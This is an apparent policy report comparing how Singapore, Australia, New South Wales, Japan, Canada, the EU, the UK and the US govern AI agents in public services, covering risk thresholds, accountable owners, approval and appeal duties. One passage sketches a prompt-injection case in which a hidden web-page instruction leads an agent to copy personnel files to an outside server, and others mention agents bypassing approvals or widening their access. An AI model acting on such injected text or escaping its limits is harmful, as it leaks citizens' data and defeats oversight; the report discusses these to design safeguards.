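The organisation that wants to use the agent also decides which of the agent's risks matter. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* suggests that governments score each risk for impact and likelihood, and count it as relevant if it scores at least 3 on both, or at least 4 for impact, however unlikely it is. An impact of 3 means a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 or minor, reversible harm to people, such as stress. An impact of 5 means a loss above $1 million, major irreversible harm or criminal liability.

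Even this cautious setting can miss errors that matter to the people affected. Suppose an agent might wrongly suspend a restaurant's licence for one evening. An official could give this an impact of 3, because the loss is small and the office can restore the licence, and a likelihood of 2, because the agent rarely makes the mistake. The risk would fall below the threshold. But if the agent handled 50,000 licences a year and made this mistake once in 1,000 cases, it would wrongly close 50 restaurants a year. The scales do not specify whether likelihood refers to a single case or to a year's work.

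Khoo and colleagues recommend that a central governance team check and audit what developers declare. In a government, this team could also set a single threshold for all departments, so that a department with an ambitious timetable could not choose a lenient threshold. Neither the framework nor IMDA's guide requires this.

### Capabilities in combination

The register attaches each risk to one part of a system, but some failures depend on several capabilities at once. For example, an agent that can read personnel files, search the web and send data to outside services could cause a serious leak if it follows a hidden instruction on a web page to copy the files to a stranger's server. The register includes both prompt injection from websites and exposure of sensitive data. However, a team that scores them separately might consider the first minor, because the agent only searches for background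 information, and the second unlikely, because only staff use the agent.

Khoo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and list "combinatorial risks" among those that may remain after an organisation applies its controls. IMDA gives more practical help: it counts the complexity of the whole system as a risk factor, recommends testing agents together as well as separately, and suggests taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted data could move through a system. In the personnel example, the map would show a path from the web page to the files and out again.

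The method also depends on getting the list of capabilities right. A participant in the ARCvisor pilot found that the tool had missed one of his system's capabilities. If he had not noticed, the assessment would have left out every risk specific to that capability.

### Lawful decisions and appeals

The nine hazards concern safety and security, and only partly cover the legal duties of a public body. They include biased decisions, and the register includes a warning about official messages that make inaccurate promises. But an agent could avoid every listed hazard and still make an unlawful decision, because none of them covers acting without legal authority, refusing an application without giving adequate reasons or denying someone a hearing.

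Classifying by type of action contributes to this gap. A receipt and a letter refusing a licence are both official communications, but only the refusal changes what the recipient may lawfully do. IMDA's guide comes closer to addressing the recipient's position by asking organisations to name a human contact for users dissatisfied with a decision. However, the contact need not have the power to change the decision, and the guide sets out no right of appeal.

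GovTech Singapore encourages organisations to add capabilities for their own field, and gives the example of a healthcare provider that separates talking to patients from supporting clinical decisions. A licensing authority could likewise separate informing applicants from refusing applications, and require legal authority, written reasons and a route of appeal for refusals, though it would have to write these capabilities and controls itself.

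### The authors' reply on residual risk

Khoo and colleagues think it unlikely that any list of controls could neutralise every threat, partly because filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones. They therefore recommend assessing the risk that remains once the controls are in place and, if it is unacceptable, adding further measures, which need not be technical. Foo and colleagues similarly warn that their tool does not guarantee that harm will be prevented without other measures, such as legal review.

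GovTech Singapore provides no standard template for this step because the answer depends so much on the use. Its fact checker shows what the step can look like. After choosing controls for the six relevant risks, the team identified three problems that could remain:

- Sophisticated prompt injection could get past the filters, so the team planned to monitor the agent's activity for anomalies.
- An early false statement could carry through later checks, so the team planned to collect users' feedback and compare it with the agent's reasoning.
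- The agent could mistake a poor source for a good one in a specialised field, so the team planned small pilots with subject experts before wider use.

IMDA also holds that some risk will always remain, and leaves each organisation to decide whether that risk is tolerable. This approach is reasonable for an internal fact checker, whose users can look up the sources themselves. It is harder to defend for a licensing agent, because the department would be accepting a risk that falls mainly on licence holders, who have no part in the assessment.

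## Assign duties to named people at every stage (Australia and Japan)

The approach in Australia and Japan gives named people specific duties when a department designs an agent, runs it and switches it off. The reasoning is that controls fail when nobody is responsible for them. Someone has to choose the agent's permissions, check that they still work after a software update and close the agent's account when the job ends. An official also has to decide whether to accept the agent's remaining risks, and someone has to notice if those risks grow.

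Australia's federal government has one standard for agencies that build their own agents. New South Wales focuses on a single owner for each agent, while Japan divides duties among the people who use, administer and develop a central platform.

### Australia's numbered criteria

The Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA) addendum extends the agency's technical standard for all AI, which still applies. Each numbered statement gives an aim, and the criteria under it describe how to meet it. AGT.3.4, for example, is the fourth criterion under the statement on design. The DTA lists eight new statements with 25 criteria, arranged by stage. For shutdown, it adds details about agents to a criterion from the main standard.

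Criteria appear under the heading "Agencies must" or "Agencies should". Those on governance, design and shutdown divide as follows:

| Stage | Agencies must | Agencies should |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole life of the system | Make a person accountable (AGT.1.1); keep a person in or on the loop (AGT.1.2); explain how the system makes decisions (AGT.1.3) | Set up an orchestration layer (AGT.1.4); control what agents remember (AGT.2.1) |
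| Design | Define needs and goals (AGT.3.1); put tasks in order (AGT.3.2); set limits (AGT.3.3); build in fail-safes (AGT.3.4) | Choose and restrict tools (AGT.3.5); define decision points (AGT.3.6); plan for growth (AGT.3.7) |
| Shutdown | Securely shut down or reuse the system's resources (Criterion 147) | |

The document calls itself best-practice guidance, so "must" probably means that an agency has to meet these criteria to claim that it follows the standard, whereas it can depart from a "should" and still make that claim. The word does not make the guidance legally binding.

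Agencies must make someone accountable but can choose how, because AGT.1.1 and AGT.1.3 introduce their suggested measures with "This may include". The DTA is stricter about data. Agencies "must not progress" beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that data quality, governance and security suit the agent's level of autonomy.

Some important safeguards are only recommended, including requiring approval before an agent uses a high-impact tool and preventing agents from bypassing approvals. AGT.1.2 does require a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions, but this could mean stopping an action that has already begun, which gives less protection than approving it beforehand.

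### Accountability, oversight and explanation

Under the DTA's AGT.1.1, agents are responsible for tasks, but a human is accountable for the results. For example, a licensing office might record that one agent checks applications and another drafts letters, and name the official accountable for both. The official remains accountable even if the agents make a series of decisions on their own. The office should also keep records that link the official to the agents' actions, and it should decide who is accountable for information from outside systems.

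The criterion does not specify what rank, training or powers the official needs, or how many agents she may oversee, so an agency could meet it by putting a junior manager's name in a register.

AGT.1.2 requires a human in the loop or on the loop. The DTA's background page also lists a human-out-of-the-loop mode, which relies on later audits and samples, but an agency that used only this mode would not meet AGT.1.2.

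The two pages are consistent only if audits and samples supplement live oversight. The DTA's launch announcement (2026) supports this stricter reading by describing "continuous supervision" by authorised staff who can monitor a system in real time and stop it.

That would be expensive for routine work. An agent that tags scanned letters overnight would need someone on the night shift, even if a clerk could easily correct the tags in the morning. Singapore's IMDA considers continuous supervision of every agent impractical. The DTA could resolve the conflict by letting staff check low-impact, easily reversed actions afterward.

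AGT.1.3 requires agencies to explain how an agentic system makes decisions. Suggested methods include saving a language model's written reasoning and collecting data about each run. If the reasoning might reveal personal information, the agency can use a separate decision record. The accountable official can inspect these records, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

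### From design to shutdown

The DTA's design criteria require an agency to divide large goals into small tasks, give each agent a narrow role and avoid giving two agents the same job. As in Canada and Singapore, each agent needs its own identity and limited access, which it must not be able to widen.

The agency also has to plan for failure. AGT.3.4 covers automatic rollbacks, alerts and kill switches that stop an agent or a whole system. Staff set minimum technical requirements for the switches and link them to operational controls. If an agent corrects itself by evaluating its own work, the agency must be able to audit those corrections too.

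An agent may keep information in memory for one task, for a session or for months. A licensing agent with long-term memory might store the fact that a restaurant disputed a fee last year and give its next application extra scrutiny because of it. Under AGT.2.1, agencies should decide what an agent may store and for how long, remove outdated information and have rules for handling contradictory memories. They should also keep the information that record-keeping duties require, including prompts that agents write.

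When agencies shut down an agent, the DTA requires them to stop its processes, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools, logs and other resources. If staff delete the logs too soon, a restaurant owner who challenges a suspension six months later might find the evidence gone. The official in charge of shutdown therefore needs to know how long people have to challenge the agent's past decisions.

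The design and shutdown criteria impose duties on "agencies" and leave each agency to divide the work among its staff. The New South Wales guide assigns more of these duties to a particular person.

### One owner for each agent in New South Wales

Digital NSW suggests that agencies assign one accountable owner to each agent. The owner comes from the business side if the agent automates a business process or deals with customers, and from IT if it automates systems or infrastructure. A licensing agent would therefore have an owner who understands licensing, even if IT staff maintain the software.

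For agents that span both functions or work with other agents, the guide suggests a primary accountable owner, usually from the business area, and a secondary responsible owner, usually from IT. A system owner oversees any workflow that involves several agents. The guide does not specify who decides if the business owner wants to keep an agent running and the IT owner wants to stop it.

The guide lists 15 responsibilities for owners, which agencies should adjust to the agent's risk. Owners decide what the agent may do, what needs approval and what only people may do, and make sure the agent cannot change these limits. They monitor its actions and costs, tell people when they are dealing with an agent, and check for bias and declining quality. They also prepare for outages, track changes to the underlying model and help train staff. A less common duty is to compare the results of people alone,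 the agent alone and both together.

Three checklists cover the period before full use:

- The screening checklist has ten items, such as unstructured input, frequent work and a process whose next step depends on the last result. The more items apply, the stronger the case for an agent. If few do, the agency should consider simpler automation or a chatbot.
- The pilot checklist has 17 items. Staff record how long the work takes and how many errors occur without the agent, estimate costs, set permissions and test the shutdown process. They also make sure that the agency can export a record of inputs, actions and outputs if someone challenges a result. Digital NSW recommends starting with low-risk pilots, minimal autonomy and a human in the loop.
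- The production checklist has 13 items. The agency obtains senior approval, enters the agent in its asset register, trains the owner and tests manual takeover in realistic conditions.

The screening checklist has a serious gap because none of its ten items covers how much harm a mistake could do or whether the law allows software to take the step. An agent that suspended licences could score highly because the work is frequent, complex and easy to measure. The later checklists cover risk, but by then the agency may have spent money and promised savings.

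The production checklist also limits each owner to three to five agents unless the agency approves an exemption. None of the other documents covered here sets such a specific limit on an owner's workload. With a limit of five, an agency with 1,000 agents would need at least 200 owners and would have to plan for their time.

Counting agents is a crude measure of an owner's workload, however. An agent that books meeting rooms counts the same as one that handles 50,000 licence applications. An agency could also combine five simple agents into a complex one and appear to have reduced the owner's workload. A better limit would account for how many actions the agents perform, how much harm they could do and how often they need attention.

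Before putting an agent into full use, the agency updates its assessment under the state's AI Assessment Framework, because the agent's scope, data or technical environment may have changed since the pilot. According to the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, a redesign cut the time an assessment takes from days to less than 30 minutes. The framework automatically identifies higher-risk systems for review.

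The government gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services. The framework would rate it high risk because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive. The agency would need a privacy assessment, legal and security reviews, and accessibility measures, and would submit the chatbot to the AI Review Committee for independent oversight. This lets someone other than the owner object. But the quick first assessment still depends on accurate answers from the agency, which may want the project to go ahead.

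### Users, administrators and developers in Japan

Japan's Digital Agency has built agents into Gennai, its AI platform for government staff, so it can write one set of duties for everyone involved. Agent Chat, the simpler of the platform's two agent tools, carries out several tasks from a plain-language instruction and can search the web and handle files. Gennai Kobo, the more powerful tool, gives an official a personal workspace for building applications.

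The Gennai standard, as 春夏冬 describes it, divides duties among three groups:

- Users are the officials who give agents work. They check results, limit the files an agent can affect and back up important ones. They may use only AI services that their organisation has approved.
- Administrators include each ministry's chief AI officer, project office and system managers. They track usage and costs, control access and put safety measures in place.
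- Developers are the Digital Agency staff who plan, build and run Gennai. They keep development and testing separate from the live system, require approval for changes to it and maintain an audit trail that nobody can alter.

The standard prohibits officials from copying AI output into administrative materials or official documents without checking it. Under the standard, they should confirm important information against laws, published documents or other original sources, and repeat calculations by another method. This gives a manager something to verify, because a note of the sources an official consulted is evidence that she checked a report, while her signature shows only that she approved it.

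The ban does not cover everything an agent can do, such as overwriting a file without anyone copying its output into a document. Other rules address this risk by requiring users to check what the agent is going to do and verify the result. Users must also limit searches about individuals to what their duties require. They may not use AI to infer a person's undisclosed beliefs, predict their behaviour or build a profile of them from several sources.

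Access rules are stricter for Gennai Kobo than for Agent Chat. Officials can use Agent Chat once they accept the warnings it displays. They can use Kobo only if they reach a set standard in a literacy check or similar test and their administrator has confirmed them. Kobo users must not run a process they do not understand. If something looks wrong, they must stop at once and tell an administrator.

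Le Fil IA's *Agents IA* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article, reported that the standard has only two risk levels and that users rate the risk themselves. So an official who wants to use an agent would be the first to judge whether it needs further scrutiny. If users think a use is likely to be high-risk, they report its purpose, risks and safeguards to the chief AI officer.

### Agent rules in Japan's generative AI guideline

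The government's wider guideline, which デジタル社会推進会議幹事会 issued, gives duties to chief AI officers and to the officials who plan, develop, provide and use AI systems. Each chief AI officer writes the ministry's rules, arranges training and makes the final decision on whether a use is high-risk. The officer also reports on the ministry's systems to an expert advisory board about once a quarter. The officials who provide a system run it, monitor its output and test major model updates before staff use them.

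The guideline also covers platforms on which officials can build agents. The ministry must either restrict agents that act without anyone judging their output, or require staff to report such agents to the chief AI officer, directly or through the provider, before using them. The rule does not expressly require the officer's permission.

The advisory board discussed a draft of the rule in March 2026, according to the minutes in デジタル庁's *第3回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026). Digital Agency officials explained that staff could connect an agent to an email application and let it reply without anyone reading the message. Commercial products already offered this feature, so ministries needed to decide how far to allow it.

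Japan's government is considering how the guideline should deal with agents' permissions and human checks, 春夏冬 reported. One proposal would have staff confirm actions they could not undo, such as sending money. This would bring Japan closer to Canada's approval rule, but it would not cover reversible actions such as suspending a restaurant's licence.

### Many systems or one platform

Australia's model allows each agency to choose an agent that suits its work. The people who run a licensing agent can work alongside the people who understand licensing, and a technical fault in one agency's system doesn't have to affect the others. But every agency has to interpret the 25 criteria, find qualified staff and build its own controls. A small agency may have nobody who can test a kill switch properly.

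A central platform lets one expert team do much of this work. If the Digital Agency finds a weakness in how Gennai's agents handle files, it can fix the problem for every ministry at once. It can also build rules into the software. At the March meeting, a parliamentary vice-minister suggested that the system could restrict the entry of confidential information, because people might struggle to follow a growing list of rules.

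Central control also means that a faulty update could affect thousands of officials at once. Errors could also spread through the platform's library. Digital Agency slides from September 2026 describe reusable "skills", which contain the steps, criteria and reference material an agent needs for a job. Officials will be able to share them across ministries and adapt them. An official who downloads a skill for checking grant applications would be responsible for its results, but might not notice that its author had left out an exception.

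Responsibility for Gennai is also split between government bodies. Ministries set their own rules on what information staff may enter, and can run their own copies of the platform at their own risk. The government's guideline calls for a clear division of responsibility when the Digital Agency provides a system that other ministries use.

A central platform looks better for security, logging and updates, because few ministries could do these jobs as well on their own. The ministry that uses an agent is better placed to judge whether the agent's work is lawful and useful. No published comparison shows which arrangement leads to fewer errors, and Gennai's agents have been in use for less than two months.

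### Can the owner control the agent?

When an agent has a named owner, the public knows whom to ask about a problem, and a manager can't assume that the IT department is dealing with it. The owner is responsible throughout the agent's life, whereas approval applies only when the agent is about to act. Naming an owner also works with any technology and fits governments in which officials already answer to their superiors for other people's work.

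But an owner can control an agent only with enough knowledge, time and authority, and few people have all the knowledge needed. The head of a licensing office may recognise an unlawful suspension but not know that a new model has started to misread scanned forms. To address this, New South Wales adds an IT owner, and Japan tests people before they use Kobo. Even so, an official who passes may struggle to understand every command in a sequence of several hundred.

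Practical training has started on a small scale. 日本時事新聞's *政府職員が自らAIエージェントを試作 デジタル庁が初のワークショップ、27組織34人参加* (2026) reported that the Digital Agency's first workshop on building agents, on 17 November 2026, was for 34 officials from 27 organisations. About 20 technical advisers from 11 companies were to help them, a level of support the agency could not provide to 180,000 people.

Time may be an even greater constraint. An owner in New South Wales has 15 duties for each agent, so an owner with five agents would have up to 75. In Japan, much of the pressure falls on chief AI officers, who may also be their ministry's digital chief or deputy. If one Gennai user in 100 built an agent that acted without checks, and ministries allowed such agents, their chief AI officers would together receive 1,800 reports.

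Members of Japan's advisory board raised this concern before the rule took effect. One warned that chief AI officers could face an enormous workload, and another questioned whether they should receive every report about an agent. The board also heard that ministries might disagree about what counts as a serious impact. Digital Agency officials replied that there were still few high-risk cases and that a central advice desk was helping to keep judgements consistent. The desk may not be enough once thousands of staff build agents.

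Authority is the easiest of the three to overlook. An owner may be responsible for an agent's errors even though a supplier chooses the model, the IT department controls the agent's account and a senior manager sets the launch date. Digital NSW expects owners to set the agent's limits and keep a way to take manual control, but does not expressly let them refuse a launch. A Gennai user can stop her own agent but cannot change the platform's models or security settings, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a fault in either.

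Before launch, a department could test whether an agent's owner can carry out her duties by asking her to stop the agent, restore a record and explain one of the agent's decisions, all without the supplier's help. If she cannot, the department would need to give her more support or reduce what the agent may do. She should also be able to delay the launch or suspend the agent without first persuading the manager who wants the savings.

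## Set duties by the effect on the person (Canada, the EU, the UK and the US)

Rules based on effect set out what a department owes the people whose cases an agent handles, which naming an owner for the agent does not settle. The department assesses how a decision could affect someone's rights, income or health, and it has greater duties when the possible effect is more serious. In the pure form of this approach, the duties are the same whether an agent, a spreadsheet or a fixed-rule program makes the decision.

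The main argument for this approach is that losing a rent subsidy harms a tenant equally, whatever software was involved. If the law already entitles her to notice, reasons and an appeal, a department that switches to agents still owes her all three, so little law specific to agents is needed. The approach also avoids disputes over what counts as "agentic", on which official documents disagree. A department could escape a rule written for agents by calling its product workflow automation, but it would find it harder to deny that someone lost a subsidy.

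### Canada's directive on automated decisions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system, with or without AI, "used to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". An administrative decision is one that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

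The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, gives five conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- One of about 97 federal institutions uses it. The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's child benefit, is not among them.
- The department developed, bought or significantly modified it after 1 April 2020.
- It plays a part in an administrative decision.
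- It replaces or assists human judgement.
- It affects real clients, which includes people in a pilot.

A system can play a part in a decision even if an official makes the final choice. It does so if it summarises a client's file for the officer who decides on eligibility, or matches data from several sources and shows the officer the result. The directive does not cover checking that an applicant has filled in all the mandatory fields, or applying an age limit that a regulation states explicitly.

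Before launch, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program has to complete and publish an impact assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* covers effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, and takes account of how long the effects last and whether the department can reverse them. The answers produce a percentage score, which places the system at one of four levels. As the directive stood in April 2024, the levels worked like this:

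| Level | Expected impact | Human involvement | Notice to clients | Expert review | Who approves the launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | Not required | Not required | None | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | Not required | Plain-language notice in every service channel | At least one expert | No special approval |
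| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | People step in at set points and make the final decision | As for II, plus published details of the system | At least one expert | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | As for III | As for III | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

The duty to explain also grows with a system's impact. The department can publish a general account of common results for a lowest-impact system, but for a high-impact system it has to give the client a plain-language explanation with every refusal and say how to challenge it. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set out revisions to the wording that November.

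The boundary between levels II and III matters most for agents, because a level II system can refuse someone without a person reviewing the case. A department might rate the loss of one month's rent subsidy as moderate and short-term. If the tenant then loses her home, the impact was high and hard to reverse. The department answers the assessment's questions itself, so the rating depends largely on whether its staff consider the risk of eviction as well as the lost subsidy.

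### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk because of what they can do to people. One is public authorities' use of AI to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

Before using such a system, an authority must assess its effects on fundamental rights. It must also keep the system's logs, tell people that the system helps make decisions about them, and assign trained staff with real power to oversee it. The supplier has to design the system so that these staff can override its output, stop it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

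These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is for public authorities, its supplier and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

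The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems in general. The date seems to apply only to systems already on the market, because the sentence that sets it is in a paragraph about those systems. On this reading, authorities have a reason to launch before they are ready, since one that launched a benefits agent in November 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply, while one that launched it in January 2028 would have to comply at once.

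The list also has gaps. The July regulation's introductory text gives tools that score applicants for public permits and licences as an example of bias in "other AI systems", which suggests that EU lawmakers did not regard them as high-risk. If so, an agent that wrongly refused a restaurant its licence could fall outside these duties, even though the owner might lose her livelihood.

There is also an exemption for systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for someone else's assessment. Suppliers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they still have to register it in an EU database, as Cooley notes. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, for example by evaluating their finances.

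The rules give agents no special treatment. The European Union regulation lists agentic AI among the technology codes for bodies that certify AI systems, but the code adds no duties for an authority that uses an agent.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A public body can make such decisions if a law authorises them and protects the people affected. Otherwise it needs a person in the process, and regulators expect that person to contribute meaningfully. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the Dutch regulator's July 2025 guidance requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use.

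### The UK's looser limit on automated decisions

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies on data protection law and administrative rules. The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, is guidance for departments, and one of its ten principles is meaningful human control at the right stages. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments must publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. Researchers and journalists can use these records to learn that a tool exists and what it is for, but a claimant can't use them to find out what happened in her own case.

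UK law on automated decisions has recently become more permissive. The earlier rules were a general prohibition with limited exceptions, as Chambers' *The new Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains. Brightmine's *Recruitment data* notes that the 2025 Act removed the restrictions from 5 February 2026 but still requires safeguards. Both sources were written for employers, but the change also covers public bodies. An authority can now let software alone make most significant decisions about people, but it must tell them about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide a human review if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, which many benefit claims contain.

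These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, token oversight does not count as involvement under draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator. The reviewer must have real authority, understand what the output is based on and be able to override it. So if a department wrongly counts a hurried clerk's check as meaningful involvement, claimants get neither a proper review nor the safeguards that should apply without one.

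The regulator also published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. It regards organisations as responsible for how their agents use personal data, and expects agents to increase automated decision-making. It warns against setting an agent's purpose too broadly. A purpose such as "help with housing claims" could justify opening almost any file about a tenant.

### High-impact AI in the United States

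The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, binds federal agencies. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The budget office presumes that some uses meet this test, including deciding benefit claims, checking continued eligibility and detecting fraud. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

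Unlike Canada's directive, the US memo excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Such a system could therefore refuse a claim without triggering the duties that could apply if an AI agent refused it, so the memo only partly follows the principle that duties should not depend on the technology used.

Agencies have to apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI:

- Test it before use in a way that reflects real conditions.
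- Complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system.
- Monitor it for poor performance and harm.
- Train the people who operate it.
- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

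Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. A chief AI officer can waive a practice if it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies should still apply the practices and let people opt out where possible. Canada's rules, by contrast, apply in full to any pilot that contributes to real decisions.

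The memo was still in use in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, applied it to recruitment. Under OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, agencies with high-impact uses must follow the minimum practices or request a waiver. But OPM concluded that most uses of AI to evaluate applicants are not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). In OPM's view, if an official independently reviews the data, examines the reasoning and adopts the result, that review justifies the decision and the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it.

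Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool could assess, summarise and recommend candidates, and so strongly influence who gets the job, without being subject to the minimum practices. OPM's argument holds if the official examines the evidence afresh, but that takes time agencies may not have. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported this view from an IT official at the Agriculture Department that October.

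M-25-21 includes fully autonomous systems in its definition of AI but has no separate rules for agents. According to Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026), the first federal guidance specifically on agents' cybersecurity risks was the international guide to careful adoption that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also published. The guide covers security threats but not claimants' rights, which fall under other rules.

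### Twenty small steps

All four jurisdictions attach most of their duties to a decision. An agent can settle someone's claim without doing anything that looks like one.

Suppose the tenant applies for a rent subsidy and an agent processes her claim in twenty small steps. It checks that the form is complete, finds two addresses in her tax record and selects one as current. It labels the money her brother sends each month as income. Then it writes to the selected address to ask for a bank statement and waits 14 days. The tenant moved out of that flat last year, so she never sees the letter. The agent marks the claim inactive and archives it. The tenant gets no subsidy, although nobody has refused her claim or sent a refusal letter.

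The table below shows how the rules would probably apply if no official looks at the claim (second column) and if an official confirms the closure (third column).

| Rules | No official involved | An official confirms the closure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's directive | Apply | Apply |
| EU AI Act | Apply once the duties start, if the agent's purpose includes assessing eligibility | The same |
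| EU data protection law | Limit applies if archiving the claim counts as a decision | Limit applies only if the official's review was a formality |
| UK data protection law | Safeguards apply if archiving the claim counts as a decision | Safeguards apply only if the official was not meaningfully involved |
| US memo M-25-21 | Minimum practices probably apply | The agency can argue that they do not |

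Canada's directive is the easiest to apply to the agent. The Government of Canada scope guide includes systems that make one or more decisions in a series leading to the final one, and it lists classifying a client as an example. Labelling the brother's money as income is therefore enough to bring the agent under the directive. If the agent had only checked for empty fields, sent reminders and closed late claims under a deadline fixed by regulation, the department could argue that each step was clerical and that the directive did not apply. Even in the example, a team that sees its agent as a completeness checker may not notice that choosing between two addresses takes judgement.

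Dividing the work into small steps makes less difference under the EU's AI Act, where duties depend on the purpose of the whole system. The supplier cannot use the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, even though most of the twenty steps fit that description, because the agent also evaluates the tenant's finances, which is profiling.

Data protection law is less certain to apply because it requires a decision. Archiving has much the same effect on the tenant as a refusal. The EU's Court of Justice has also read "decision" broadly, holding in 2023 that a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the income label might count if it determined what happened to the claim. UK courts don't have to follow that ruling.

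The US test is the easiest to avoid by assessing each step separately. The Office of Management and Budget memo tells agencies to evaluate the AI's "specific output", and says that AI can be part of a chain of decisions in a high-impact field without being a principal basis for the result. An agency could examine twenty outputs from the handling of a benefit claim and find that none was a principal basis for closing it, although together they were the only basis. This would be a poor reading of the memo, which presumes that deciding benefit claims is high-impact.

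The same memo's section on risk describes the tenant's problem precisely. It covers cases where it is not apparent that a decision was made, such as when an AI application works in the background or "silently declines to take an action". But the passage only explains how risks arise and does not include such cases in the definition of high-impact AI.

### Whether "assist" is broad enough

Supporters of effect-based rules can reply that the twenty steps are a problem only if a rule is worded narrowly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers. An agent assists judgement as soon as it chooses an address or labels a payment, however many steps follow and even if an official signs at the end.

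This reply is mostly convincing for Canada, but less so for the other regimes. The US test of "a principal basis" depends on how much an output contributed to a decision, so an agency can admit that its agent assisted and still find that the minimum practices don't apply. The data protection rules in the EU and the UK exclude software that only assists a person who really decides.

Even in Canada, a system can comply with the directive while giving the person affected little protection. The duty to explain a refusal depends on the department recognising that it has refused someone, and in the tenant's case its records show only an inactive claim. The impact assessment has a similar weakness. Staff complete it before launch and update it on a schedule or when the system's functions or scope change. But an agent works out its steps anew for each claim, so it could start archiving claims in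 a way nobody had considered, without any change in its documented functions to trigger an update.

A department could deal with this by listing every way a claim can end, including closure for lack of a reply and waiting indefinitely. It would then treat any of these outcomes that the agent can cause as a decision requiring notice, reasons and a route of appeal. This would take a few lines in existing rules rather than a new statute for agents. The tenant would get a letter at her last two known addresses telling her that her claim was about to close and why.

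The department also needs a record of the agent's steps to give accurate reasons. In the United States, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* allows agencies to destroy some "intermediary" records once the next record exists. If the agent's note on why it chose the old address were in this category, the agency could lawfully delete it long before the tenant asked what had happened. The National Archives describes five common uses: research questions, summaries, first drafts, meeting transcripts and revisions. None involves an agent that acts on its own earlier results, so agencies need a clearer rule, such as keeping the record of each step until the appeal deadline has passed.

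The argument that agents need little law of their own is weakest when an agent does harm without making a decision. If the agent emailed the tenant's bank statement to her landlord, the rules on automated decisions would give her almost no protection, because her claim would be unaffected. Privacy law would cover the leak, but it would not require the department to take precautions in advance, such as giving the agent read-only access, capping the number of emails it can send or putting the stop switch where the agent cannot reach it.

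## Let agents complete whole services and check the results

A tenant can lose a rent subsidy because an agent wrongly closes her claim. She can also go without one because her claim waits months for an official, or because she never learns that she qualifies. Supporters of the most permissive approach argue that approval rules meant to prevent wrongful closures make these other problems worse. If a person has to approve every step, a claim that the agent processes in seconds may still wait in the same queue as before. These supporters would let the agent handle the whole service within set limits and have officials judge the results.

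### The argument for an "Agentic State"

Ilves, Kilian and colleagues set out this view in *The Agentic State* in May 2025 and published an expanded version that October. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of Estonia, was by then advising Ukraine's first deputy prime minister (EDRM, *The Agentic State*, 2025). Manuel Kilian runs the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin.

They argue that digital government has mostly put paper forms online and left the process behind them unchanged. Conventional automation can't finish the job, because many cases call for judgement or depend on scanned letters and untidy case notes. Agents can read such material, so a government could give them a goal and let them work out the steps. The paper offers three examples of goals, none of them a result from a working system:

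- approve 90 per cent of construction permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards
- issue business licences in real time, as part of cutting the time it takes to set up a business by 75 per cent
- process routine benefit claims with over 97 per cent accuracy and explain the decisions in plain language.

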